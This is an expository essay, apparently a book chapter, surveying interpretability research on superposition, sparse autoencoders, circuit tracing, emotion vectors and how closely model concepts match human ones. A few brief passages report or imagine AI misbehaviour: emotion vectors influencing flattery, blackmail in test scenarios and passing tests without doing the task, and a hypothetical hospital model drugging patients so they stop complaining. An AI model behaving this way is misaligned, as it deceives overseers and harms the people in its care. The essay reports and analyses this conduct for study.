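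A network seems to need more features than it has dimensions. It can manage this through superposition, in which features have directions that overlap slightly. Three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.87)
- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only A is present, with strength 1, the dot products with A, B and C are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A neuron that ignores negative values detects only A. If A and B are both present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and A and B each measure 0.5 instead of 1 because they interfere with each other. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together, such as those for the Eiffel Tower and quantum physics.

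The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In 10,000 dimensions, two random directions are typically within about half a degree of a right angle. Beckmann and Queloz repeat a popular estimate that 100 dimensions can easily hold 100,000 vectors at angles between 88 and 92 degrees to each other, but this is impossible. A standard result called the Welch bound implies that, with so many vectors in 100 dimensions, at least one pair must be about 6 degrees or more away from a right angle.

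### Separating features with a sparse autoencoder

Because of superposition, a single neuron can take part in dozens of unrelated features. Researchers try to separate them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations x as a list z of feature strengths and then reconstructs x from the list:

z = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d z + b_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list z is much longer than x, and training adjusts the matrices W and the constants b to minimise a loss. A common form is

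L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i z_i

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength of the features, so that most of them stay at zero, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Each feature's vector in W_d must have a fixed length, because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by shrinking z and enlarging the vectors to compensate.

With the three features above, the activations (1, 0) could come from A alone with strength 1, or from A with strength 2 and B and C with strength 1 each, because B and C together cancel half of A's contribution. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the penalty is λ for the first and 4λ for the second, so training favours the simpler one.

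The same penalty can also produce features that the original model doesn't use. Suppose A and B often occur together. Their sum, (0.5, 0.87), has length 1, so representing it with a single new feature in that direction would incur a penalty of λ, compared with 2λ for using A and B separately. The penalty therefore pushes the autoencoder to learn "A and B" as one feature, even if the model uses them separately. Beckmann and Queloz note that researchers still disagree about whether sparse autoencoders find a model's own features, since some of the learned features split or merge the model's features, or capture statistical accidents.

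People or other language models then have to name the features by examining text that activates them. *ICA Lens* shows how a name can mislead. A component labeled "Scientific research / citation" responded with a score of 16 to a formatted reference to a well-known 2017 article on transformers, but only 0.1 to an ordinary sentence about the same article. The component seems to track the format of a reference much more than the subject of science. *ICA Lens* treats its labels as working hypotheses and tests them with examples like these.

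### A theorem about hidden concepts

Sparse autoencoders rest on the assumption that features are directions. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, try to derive something like it from next-token prediction. They imagine that hidden concepts z₁ to z_ℓ, such as topic, tense or the sense of a word, generate both the text x and the next token. If f(x) is the vector that the network uses for its final scores, they prove that under certain conditions

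f(x) ≈ A [log p(z₁ | x); … ; log p(z_ℓ | x)] + b

The square brackets contain a column of numbers, one for each possible value of each concept. Each number is a log-posterior, the logarithm of that value's probability given the text. If "the muddy river bank" makes the river sense of "bank" 98 per cent probable and the financial sense 2 per cent, the entries for the two senses are −0.02 and −3.9. The matrix A combines the entries into weighted sums, and b is a constant. If the log-probability of one value changes and the rest stay the same, f(x) moves along a fixed direction.

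The result depends on these assumptions:

- The concepts take discrete values, and once they are fixed, the text contains no further information about the next token.
- The network's predictions are optimal for a model that scores tokens by dot products.
- The output vectors of different tokens vary enough to cover every dimension.
- The text almost completely determines the concepts.
- Knowing the next token, whichever it is, gives nearly the same probabilities for the concepts.

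The last two conditions fit "bank" badly, though Liu and colleagues call all the conditions mild. A text that begins "The bank" leaves the sense open. The probability of each sense also depends greatly on whether the next token is "eroded", which makes the river sense likely, or "lent", which makes the financial sense likely. The theorem therefore seems to exclude some of the cases where a concept matters most to the prediction. It also defines the hidden concepts as ones that people can interpret, so it can't show that a model's concepts are interpretable.

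Liu and colleagues' method, which builds on the theorem, can still work in cases the proof doesn't cover. It resembles a sparse autoencoder but is designed to recover log-posteriors. Since a log-posterior of zero means a concept is certainly present, the method applies its sparsity penalty to the probabilities rather than their logarithms. Liu and colleagues report that it outperformed sparse autoencoders in tests on several model families.

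### The circle of weekdays

Some features don't fit on a single line. Engels and colleagues found that language models represent the days of the week as a circle and use the circle in calculations with days (cited in Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026, *Xeno-Interpretability*). Months form a circle too.

An idealised version places day number k, counting Monday as 0, at the point (cos(360°k/7), sin(360°k/7)). Adding a day means turning by about 51.4 degrees. Friday is at 205.7 degrees, and adding four days turns it by another 205.7, to 411.4 degrees. That is the same as 51.4 degrees, which is Tuesday. If the days were on a straight line from Monday to Sunday, the same calculation would end past Sunday.

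Neither coordinate identifies the day on its own. Tuesday and Sunday both have a first coordinate of 0.62, and only the second tells them apart. A researcher looking for one direction per feature might find several that respond to different parts of the week and miss the circle. Pierucci and colleagues describe other proposals, in which categories correspond to many-sided shapes or curved surfaces, and note that there is no accepted theory of how models organise meaning.

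### Concept geometry that models share

If each network arranged its concepts in its own way, researchers would have to study every new model from scratch. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) compared 23 models from six families, with 0.4 to 32 billion parameters. They recorded the activations for about 1,000 words, each placed after the neutral phrase "Thinking of the following concept:". They then put the same words into sentences about, for example, their sensory properties or the feelings they evoke, and measured how far and in which direction the activations moved.

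Different words moved in different directions, and no single direction accounted for more than about 15 per cent of the variation. Concrete words tended to move in more uniform directions than abstract ones, and words with many close neighbours in meaning tended to move less, but these correlations were modest, mostly between 0.2 and 0.4 in size.

The pattern of movement was similar across models. To predict how "anchor" moves in one model without measuring it directly, a researcher can find the words that move most like "anchor" in another model, then average those words' movements in the first. Hu and colleagues found that such predictions were significantly better than chance. Models that scored higher on a test of general knowledge were also more similar to the reference model, Qwen2.5-32B, with a correlation of 0.78. The correlation between similarity and model size was 0.31, too weak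 to rule out chance. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that better training data could explain why more capable models resemble each other.

This limits the idea that a concept is one fixed vector. Adding the same vector everywhere can shift a model's behaviour, but it ignores how context affects each word differently. Pierucci and colleagues also cite work by Gröger, Wen and Brbić, who corrected earlier comparisons between models for differences in scale. After the correction, the evidence that models converge on one overall arrangement was much weaker, but the models still placed the same items close together. This similarity between models doesn't show that people draw the same distinctions.

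### Tracing the step from Dallas to Texas

A list of features doesn't explain how a model gets from a question to an answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might first work out that Dallas is in Texas.

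They used a method set out in a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*:

1. They trained a replacement for the model's feed-forward layers. It has 30 million features, few of them active at once, and approximates what the original layers compute.
2. They kept the attention weights that the original model had computed for the sentence, and added correction terms for whatever the replacement got wrong.
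3. They calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, and removed the weakest. The result is an attribution graph.
4. They grouped features with related meanings by hand, for instance under "Texas" or "say a capital".
5. They changed the activity of these groups in the original model to test what the graph predicted.

The graph contained a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" to "say Austin". It also contained a shortcut that led to the answer without the "Texas" step. The interventions had these effects:

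| Intervention | Effect |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" hardly changes, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" weakens and "Texas" hardly changes |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model's answer is not a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The California features came from asking the model the same question about Oakland. The swap is the most persuasive result because it changed one step and the model then gave the new state's capital. When Lindsey and colleagues inserted features for places other than US states, they sometimes had to strengthen those features to change the answer.

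Models also use intermediate steps like "Texas" to answer other questions. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) reports a test on 100 questions about capitals, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. An automatic procedure found a group of features for that step in 97 of them. Suppressing the group made the right answer less likely, and doubling the group's activity made the right answer more likely, including on questions the model had first got wrong.

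Lindsey and colleagues found a different kind of intermediate state when the model wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" and second in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line, and changing them there changed the rhyme. Changing them at other positions had no effect. The researchers found features for planned words in about half the poems they examined.

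These traces are incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even these show only a small part of what the model computes. The method also takes the attention weights as given, so it can show what the model does with information about Dallas but not why attention drew on that word. Because the interventions hold activations fixed up to a chosen layer, they guarantee some of the agreement between graph and model, so Lindsey and colleagues rely most on changes in the model's answers.

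A feature group with a fitting label may have very little effect on the model's answer. *ADAG* (2026) automatically grouped and labelled the features that Llama 3.1 8B used for the Dallas question, and then steered each group. Steering the "western state capitals" group left the probability of "Austin" at 96.5 per cent. Steering "capital city first token" made the model answer "Texas" instead, with a probability of 93.4 per cent. Steering "Dallas Texas" left "Austin" at only 52.7 per cent, with "Oklahoma" next at 22.1 per cent. All three labels sound relevant, and only steering showed which groups affected the answer. Many of the groups with the weakest effects had labels about other states and their capitals.

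### Representations of emotion

A model's activations determine whether anything in it plays the part that feelings play in Bennett's theory. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) searched for representations of emotion in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

For each of 171 emotion words, researchers had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character felt that emotion. They averaged the model's activations over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They call the resulting direction an emotion vector. They also removed patterns that were common in unemotional text.

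The vectors respond to more than emotion words. In one test, a user reported feeling great after taking Tylenol and asked for more. Raising the stated dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams made the "terrified" vector more active in the later layers, even though the rest of the cheerful message stayed the same. The early layers showed no clear difference, presumably because recognizing the danger requires combining the number with the rest of the sentence.

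To find out whether the vectors affect preferences, Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs from a list of 64 activities, and used its choices to give each activity an Elo rating, as in chess. They then added an emotion vector to the activations for half the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the ratings of those activities by an average of 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons would win about 77 per cent with the "blissful" vector and 15 per cent with the "hostile" one. They also report that emotion vectors affect how often the model flatters users, blackmails someone in test scenarios, or finds ways to pass a test without doing the task properly.

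So these representations influence the model's choices, as feelings influence ours. But in the experiment on preferences, the "blissful" vector might have acted like the model's own feeling about the activity, or it might have changed how the model represented the activity, as though the text had described it as blissful. The vectors also respond to the emotions of users and fictional characters, which fits the second explanation at least as well as the first.

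Researchers have also begun to study the mechanisms behind emotional language. According to *When Emotion Descriptors Fail*, Wang and colleagues mapped the attention heads and neurons that help produce emotional expression in a model's text. Pierucci and colleagues cite a study by Zhao and colleagues in which models' predictions about emotions formed a hierarchy that was more elaborate in larger models.

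Sofroniew and colleagues call the patterns of behaviour they found "functional emotions" and stress that these do not imply subjective experience. To look for a lasting emotional state that belonged to one speaker, they trained a classifier to detect emotions that a character hid or had no occasion to express. It did much better than chance on dialogues like those used in training, but on ordinary documents it responded weakly, and mostly to passages with no recognisable emotion. The emotion vectors mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the current or next few words. When a character described earlier as calm is mentioned again, the "calm" vector becomes active again in the later layers, so the network can recover a character's emotion from earlier text without keeping it active all the time.

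## How closely model concepts match human ones

A feature's name can fit nearly all the text that activates it even if the model's concept has different boundaries from the human one. Bennett gives no way to measure how closely two agents' symbols match, but psychologists have long had methods for comparing one person's concepts with another's. Researchers now use these methods to compare language models' concepts with people's.

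### Three yardsticks

A psychologist who wants to know what someone understands by "wolf" can collect three kinds of evidence:

- Ratings. The person places the word on scales that the psychologist has chosen, such as how exciting it is from 1 to 9.
- Free listing. The person writes down whatever comes to mind, perhaps "howls", "forest" and "fear".
- Similarity structure. The person judges how similar wolves are to other things, and the psychologist compares the whole pattern of similarities with someone else's.

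The last of these takes some arithmetic. Suppose a person rates the similarity of three animals, and a researcher measures how close together a model's vectors for the same animals lie:

| Pair | Person's rating (0 to 10) | Model's similarity (1 = same direction) |
|---|---|---|
| Dog and wolf | 9 | 0.70 |
| Dog and cat | 6 | 0.80 |
| Wolf and cat | 4 | 0.40 |

The units differ, but the researcher can compare the order of the pairs. The person ranks them 1, 2, 3 and the model ranks them 2, 1, 3. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference in rank for each pair and n is the number of pairs. In this example, the correlation is 1 − 6 × 2/24 = 0.5. Identical orders give 1, and opposite orders give −1. With a thousand words, there are 499,500 pairs to compare.

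The same table predicts that the person would remove the cat as the odd one out, while the model would remove the wolf, perhaps because dogs and cats are both pets.

This method doesn't require any number in the network to correspond to anything in a person's head, but the table records only how similar things are, not in what respect. Two people might both put dogs nearest to wolves, one because of their looks and the other because of their ancestry. They would then disagree about where to put the thylacine, an extinct marsupial that looked much like a dog.

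People also disagree with each other, so most studies estimate a human ceiling, which is how well one group's answers match another's. A model that reached the ceiling would match people's answers as closely as people match each other's.

### Ratings of words

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings of about 4,442 words by GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini with two published collections of human ratings: the Glasgow norms, from 829 people, and the Lancaster norms, from 3,500. Seven of the scales covered properties such as emotional arousal and how easy a word is to picture, six covered the senses, and five covered movements of parts of the body.

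On most of the first seven scales, the models' ratings correlated with people's above 0.5. They matched people less well on the senses and movement. The researchers also tested, for each model and scale, whether the model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with each other. They found no evidence of lower agreement in 16 of 28 comparisons on the first seven scales, 4 of 24 on the senses, and 2 of 20 on movement. GPT-4 accounted for all six of the sense and movement cases.

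A single scale can miss how properties combine. Pasta and roses may both get high ratings for smell, but pasta is more like noodles when look and taste are included. So Xu, Peng and colleagues also treated each word's ratings within a group of scales as a vector, and compared which words were similar for the models and for people. For the two OpenAI models, the match with people was almost as good on the sensory scales as on the non-sensory ones, but about 0.2 lower on the movement scales. For the two Google models, it was more than 0.2 lower on both, with no clear further drop from the senses to movement.

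These results fit Bennett's view that a creature's body shapes its concepts. GPT-4 and Gemini, which had also learned from images, were closer to people than GPT-3.5 and PaLM were on scales related to vision. The models differ in other ways too, though one would expect training on images to improve results on the visual scales.

The gap on the senses may have been partly a limitation of those models. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) collected ratings of 751 nouns from 21 newer models. On the scales for the senses, ratings from the six models with the best overall scores correlated with people's at 0.84 to 0.89. On a scale for movement, the correlation was only 0.39 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.12 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Movement is still the weak point, though the numbers aren't directly comparable with the earlier study's because the nouns and scales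 were different.

A model may also give good ratings without sharing the concepts behind them. For arousal, Xu, Peng and colleagues asked how arousing "human beings think each word is". A model can answer this from what it has learned about people. Published ratings may also appear in its training text.

### Listing what comes to mind

Chlapanis and colleagues also tested free listing, in which the model isn't told which properties matter. They repeated a study in which people had listed properties of German abstract nouns, but used English versions of 293 of the nouns. Each model wrote four properties for every noun, in ten separate runs.

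Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, then sorted the properties into four categories: the senses and movement, internal states and emotions, social matters, and verbal associations. For "art", the property "awe" would presumably count as an internal state and "creativity" as a verbal association. The researchers calculated what share of each noun's properties fell into each category. For each category, they then correlated the models' shares with people's across all the nouns. If people list many emotions for "grief" and none for "theory", a model that does the same scores well. The final score is the average of the four categories' correlations.

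The best model scored 0.375, against an estimated human ceiling of 0.974. The table compares this score with the same models' average correlation in the rating task, which had 14 scales:

| Model | Listing, 293 abstract nouns | Rating, 751 nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.375 | 0.707 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.373 | 0.703 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.301 | 0.717 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.277 | 0.760 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.264 | 0.755 |
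| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.256 | 0.719 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.196 | 0.706 |

Larger models were no better at listing. Three leading models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, gave more verbal associations and fewer internal states than people did, and resembled one another more than they resembled people. A second experiment, with 236 abstract words from another study, gave a similar result. The best model scored 0.33 in the main text and 0.36 in the appendix, against a ceiling of 0.91.

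Part of this gap may come from the method. The researchers estimated the ceiling by comparing people whose answers had been sorted by the same human coders, but a language model sorted the models' answers. Any consistent difference in sorting would lower the match between models and people without lowering the ceiling. In the second experiment, the coding model agreed with the original study's labels on 69 per cent of properties, slightly more often than two human coders agreed with each other. In the first experiment, Chlapanis and colleagues had a person re-sort some of the models' answers, which changed the scores by only about 0.01, though that person wasn't one of the original coders either.

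Models also fell short of humans on concrete words, where the best model scored 0.53 and the human ceiling was above 0.9. So some of the gap on abstract words probably comes from the sorting, or from how models write lists of any kind. Chlapanis and colleagues argue instead that the gap is specific to abstract concepts, because models did better on concrete ones.

Even so, the difference between listing and rating is too large to ignore. In the rating task, the best model scored 0.76. The human ceiling is 0.89 according to the main text but 0.78 according to the appendix, which explains the calculation. If the appendix is right, the best model's ratings are almost as close to people's ratings as people's are to one another's.

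Unlike rating, free listing tests whether a model uses an association without being reminded of it. To rate how strongly "funeral" relates to emotion, a model only needs to have learned that funerals are emotional. When asked to list whatever it associates with the word, the same model may leave out emotion and write "burial", "cemetery" and "ceremony" instead.

Chlapanis and colleagues found further signs that the information is available in two small Gemma models. Some features had correlations of 0.6 to 0.8 with people's ratings, and strengthening the feature that best matched internal states made the model list more such states. They attribute the gap to training on text prediction. Alternatively, later training may reward answers that read like definitions, so a model writes "fairness" for "justice". The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

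The distinctions a model uses matter more for predicting its behavior than those it can report. Listing properties is only one way to use a concept. A model might leave emotions out of its list for "funeral" and still consider them when advising someone what to say to a widow.

### Comparing similarity structure

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, studied models, mainly Llama 3 70B, that had been trained only to predict text, without later training on instructions or human ratings. Because a single word such as "bat" can be ambiguous, they used descriptions instead. They gave the model several descriptions, each followed by the right word, and then a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite". They took the activations from which it predicted "moon" as its representation of the concept. With 24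 examples, the model produced the right word 89 per cent of the time.

The researchers tested whether the model was only copying by including the new description among the examples, paired with a wrong label. When this was the only example, the model repeated the wrong label. As they added correct examples for other concepts, it gave the right word more often. So the model used the other examples to work out what kind of answer the task required.

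They then compared its representations with human judgments, and with FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector:

| Test | Llama 3 70B | FastText | Human ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of word pairs (rank correlation) | 0.78 | 0.46 | Not reported |
| Odd one out of three objects | 52% | 43% | 68% |
| Sorting objects into categories such as animals and food | 91% | 78% | Not reported |

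Guessing would give 33 per cent in the odd-one-out test, so the model's score was slightly more than halfway between guessing and the ceiling. The model did worst where people had chosen by colour or texture. People had seen pictures of the objects, while the model had only descriptions, so part of the shortfall may be because the model lacked information about the particular pictures.

The model's representations also predicted how people rated things on 52 graded scales, such as the speed of animals, with a median correlation of 0.82. However, the researchers warn that models don't necessarily use these representations when they write ordinary text. The rating task can also reveal knowledge that a model doesn't normally use.

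**Typical and untypical members.** People think of a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models show the same pattern, using 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments of the 1970s. It used an algorithm to group the items by their vectors in more than 40 models, then compared the groups with the human categories. On a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models reached about 0.55 at their best layer. BERT-large, an early model with only 340 million parameters, reached 0.60.

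Models matched human judgments much less closely on which members of a category are typical. Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's vector was to the vector for its category's name, such as "robin" to "bird", and correlated this closeness with people's typicality ratings. For most models, the correlation was below 0.2.

The apparent conflict with the strong results on graded scales such as speed may arise because typicality combines many properties and because the two teams took their vectors from different places. Shani and colleagues' main results on typicality used the vectors that represent words as they enter the network, before context changes them. Xu, Zhang and colleagues used activations that the model computed from a full description and many examples. In Shani and colleagues' own tests, the layers that separated categories best were worse at capturing typicality. A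 model has many vectors for "robin", and researchers have no agreed way to decide which is its concept of a robin.

**Whether models compress more.** Shani and colleagues also claim that models organise concepts more economically than people do. They score any way of grouping items with

L = I(X; C) + β · (1/|X|) Σ_c Σ_{i in c} ‖e_i − ē_c‖²

I(X; C) is the number of bits of information an item's group gives about the item's identity. It is 1 bit for eight animals in two groups of four, and 3 bits if each animal has its own group. The other term is the average squared distance between each item's vector e_i and the centre of its group, ē_c. It is zero when every item has its own group, and grows as the items within groups become less similar. The researchers set β, the weight of this term, to 1. A low score means the items fall into a few compact groups.

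The models' groups scored lower than the human categories in every case. Shani and colleagues conclude that the models' concepts are more statistically efficient, while people's concepts are richer and allow more flexible thinking.

But the method almost guarantees this result. The models' groups came from k-means, which looks for groups with the smallest squared distances from their centres, and the formula's second term measures those same distances. The formula also uses the model's vectors for both sets of groups. People didn't form their categories to be compact in a model's vector space, so those categories would probably score worse however people's minds worked. If the researchers had measured distances by people's similarity judgments, groups based on those judgments would presumably have scored better than the model's.

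In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) studied what makes a model's similarity judgments more human. To avoid choosing a vector, they asked each of 77 open models 35,000 questions about 128 familiar objects, such as "which item is most similar to a lion: a banjo or a car?" They used the answers to place each model's objects as points in a 30-dimensional space. They then compared this with a similar space based on 4.7 million odd-one-out judgments by 12,340 people, after rotating, scaling and shifting one set of points to fit the other as closely as possible.

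Instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests, matched people significantly better than models without this training. Models with larger attention heads also matched people better. Parameter count and training on images made little difference.

Instruction tuning may improve a model's answers more than its concepts. A model that has only learned to continue text may not treat a question as something to answer, which would make its choices noisier. Xu, Zhang and colleagues looked at activations instead of answers and found substantial agreement with people in models without instruction tuning. This suggests that much of the structure is there before instruction tuning, and that tuning makes it easier to reach with a question.

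**Years as points in time.** Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *The Other Mind*, had 12 models rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524. For most models, the formula that best predicted the ratings was this distance between years i and j on the same side of a reference year R, which the researchers set at 2025:

d(i, j) = | log|R − i| − log|R − j| |

By this formula, 2005 and 2015 are log(20/10), or about 0.69, apart, while 1815 and 1825 are only log(210/200), or about 0.05, apart. Recent decades therefore seem longer than distant ones. This resembles the Weber–Fechner law, which says that people perceive many quantities logarithmically. The pattern was clearer in larger models.

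No people rated the years in this experiment, so it shows that the models fit a law about human perception, not that they match people's ideas of time. The models also rated future years as more alike than past ones, and without human ratings we can't tell whether people would do the same. Li and colleagues found a similar uneven spacing of years in separate models that turn text into vectors. They infer that the training text already contains the pattern, so a model could have acquired it without experiencing the passage of time. They warn that models could also develop "alien cognitive frameworks" that people can't intuitively predict, which is possible, but their experiment found a resemblance to people.

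### Do models converge on one representation?

If capable models all came to organise the world in the same way, one might hope this was also the human way, or at least the correct one. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that models are moving towards such a common representation. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only the shadows of real things on a cave wall. Pictures and captions are like different shadows of the same world, so networks that learn from either should develop similar representations as they improve. Fewer representations are also suitable for a network that has to solve many tasks than for one that has to solve a few.

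Huh and colleagues tested whether language and vision models represent things similarly, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found its nearest neighbours in a vision model, then checked how many matched the nearest neighbours of its caption in a language model. If six of a dog picture's ten nearest neighbours are also among the ten nearest for its caption, the picture scores 0.6. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those in vision models. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that different senses may carry different information, which could prevent full convergence. For example, touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

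*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that two features of the usual comparisons make large models look more alike than they are. Many similarity measures give unrelated networks a positive score, which rises with the number of dimensions. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances to match well by luck.

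To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so they no longer matched their pictures, and repeated the comparison many times. This gives a threshold τ that scores for unrelated representations rarely exceed. The corrected score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ), where s is the original score, or zero if s is below τ. Suppose a small model scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40, and a large one scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.52. Both corrected scores are about 0.17, so the large model's apparent advantage disappears.

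They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned pictures. For a measure that compares the whole pattern of similarities, the correction reduced the correlation with the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For the nearest-neighbour measure, the correlation stayed near 0.85. There was little to correct in that measure because, with ten neighbours and 1,024 items, unrelated networks of any size would share only about 1 per cent of neighbours by chance.

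Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which things are close to each other, but not clearly on the overall arrangement or exact distances. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and describe it as a refinement of the Platonic one. There could still be a wider trend, since a correlation of 0.45 remains.

Two replies appeared within months. One, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026), argues that Gröger and colleagues had changed two things at once, because their local measure depended only on which items were neighbours, while their global measures also depended on distances. The study instead connected all the items in each model with the shortest possible network of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and counted the links that two models shared. Better models shared more links, even after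 the correction. This trend flattened when the links also had to match closely in length.

Their measure is less global than it sounds. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these make up at least half of its links. Two models could therefore share many links just because their items have the same close neighbours. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can itself remove the global trend, because of how it treats the best match over many layers. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

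However this dispute is resolved, models could converge on concepts that all differ from ours in the same way. In the free-listing experiments, leading models resembled one another more than they resembled people.

Similarity alone also can't settle what a representation is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) illustrates this with what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose a pattern in a network activates for dogs and for some foxes at dusk. It might represent dogs and sometimes be wrong, or it might represent "dogs or foxes at dusk" and always be right. Both descriptions fit the activations. The paper recommends studying what representations do in a task as well as what they correlate with.

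### Agreement on ninety-nine cases out of a hundred

The same problem can arise with the word "harm". Suppose a person and a model each judge 100 acts. Both call 49 harmful, including thefts, assaults and cruel lies, and 50 harmless. They disagree about one, in which a nurse secretly gives a neglected patient a drug that makes him content with his neglect. The person calls this harmful, but the model does not, because it is actually sorting acts by whether anyone complains about them. In the other 99 cases, the two distinctions give the same answer.

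The person and the model agree 99 per cent of the time, and their judgments have a correlation of 0.98, which matches the highest human ceilings in the studies above. A researcher would have good reason to call the model's concept human-like.

Suppose a hospital uses the model to reduce complaints without harming anyone. The model rejects the 49 acts it counts as harmful, but not the drug, which may be the cheapest way to stop the complaints. It might then choose the drug for every patient. A case that made up 1 per cent of the test would then make up all of the model's actions, because searching for the best permitted action favours acts that the model permits but people would forbid.

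A larger test would help only if it included such cases. If one act in a hundred were of this kind, a random sample of 300 acts would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. But researchers draw their samples from familiar words, objects and situations, so if nobody has thought of the drug yet, no sample will include it, however large.

People disagree with each other about unusual cases, so a disagreement between a person and a model about such a case doesn't prove that the model's concept is alien. One of the classic experiments that Shani and colleagues used found that membership of everyday categories is a matter of degree. Two people might well disagree about whether the drug harms the patient if he says he is happier. But they could usually explain their reasons, and each could understand where the other drew the line.

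To find out where the model draws the line between harmful and harmless, a researcher could change one detail of a case at a time. If adding a complaint about the drug from the patient's daughter makes the model call the drug harmful, and changing other details doesn't affect its judgment, then that judgment probably depends on the complaint. But the researcher has to suspect that complaints matter before designing the test.

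## Putting a model's internal states into words

If researchers could read what a model's internal states are about, they would not need to guess that the model sorts acts by complaints. Several methods now translate activations into words. Each has a score or test for its translations, but a translation can do well on it and still mislead readers.

### Automatic labels for features

A sparse autoencoder can produce millions of features, too many for people to name, so researchers have language models propose a description of each, such as "fire". To test a description, they have a model predict, from the description alone, how active the feature will be in new passages, then compare the predictions with the feature's measured activity.

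Suppose the feature labeled "fire" actually responds to any emergency, and the test uses ten passages about burning buildings and ten about gardening. The label would still predict all twenty correctly. The mistake would show up only if the test included an emergency without fire, such as a flood. The test also checks only what activates the feature, not how the model uses it. *ADAG* found groups of features that hardly affected the model's answer, even though their labels fit.

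David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, raises two more doubts about the features found in Claude 3 Sonnet. Just under half of them seemed interpretable, but Claude itself interpreted them. If Claude's idea of a bridge differs from ours, its labels will reflect the difference, and a test that also relies on Claude's judgment may not reveal it. Chalmers also discusses a feature labeled "sycophancy", which is active when the model flatters someone. People can flatter without having the concept of flattery, so this label may describe a habit of the model rather than something it represents.

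### Translating activations into text and back

A feature's label stays the same wherever the feature is active. A natural language autoencoder instead writes a new description for each activation vector. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two copies of the model they wanted to study:

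1. The verbaliser receives an activation vector in the place where a token's vector would normally go, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The reconstructor reads only this description and computes a vector from it.
3. Training adjusts both networks to bring the reconstructed vector closer to the original.

The score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

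Here h is the original activation vector, ĥ is the reconstruction, h̄ is the average activation vector, and E is an average over many texts. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always produced h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the mean squared distance between the activations and h̄ is 0.5 and the reconstruction's mean squared error is 0.15, the score is 0.7.

At first the verbaliser writes nonsense, because it has never been given an activation from a later layer in place of a token. The researchers therefore began by training both networks on summaries of the text before each activation. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote these summaries when asked to imagine what a language model reading the text would be "thinking" about. Scores were 0.3 to 0.4 after this step and rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 when the two networks were trained together.

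The method can reveal things nobody thought to look for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian even before the prompt's one obvious cue, the word "vodka". This made the researchers suspect the training data, where they found foreign-language prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the responses.

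### Why good reconstruction does not guarantee a good translation

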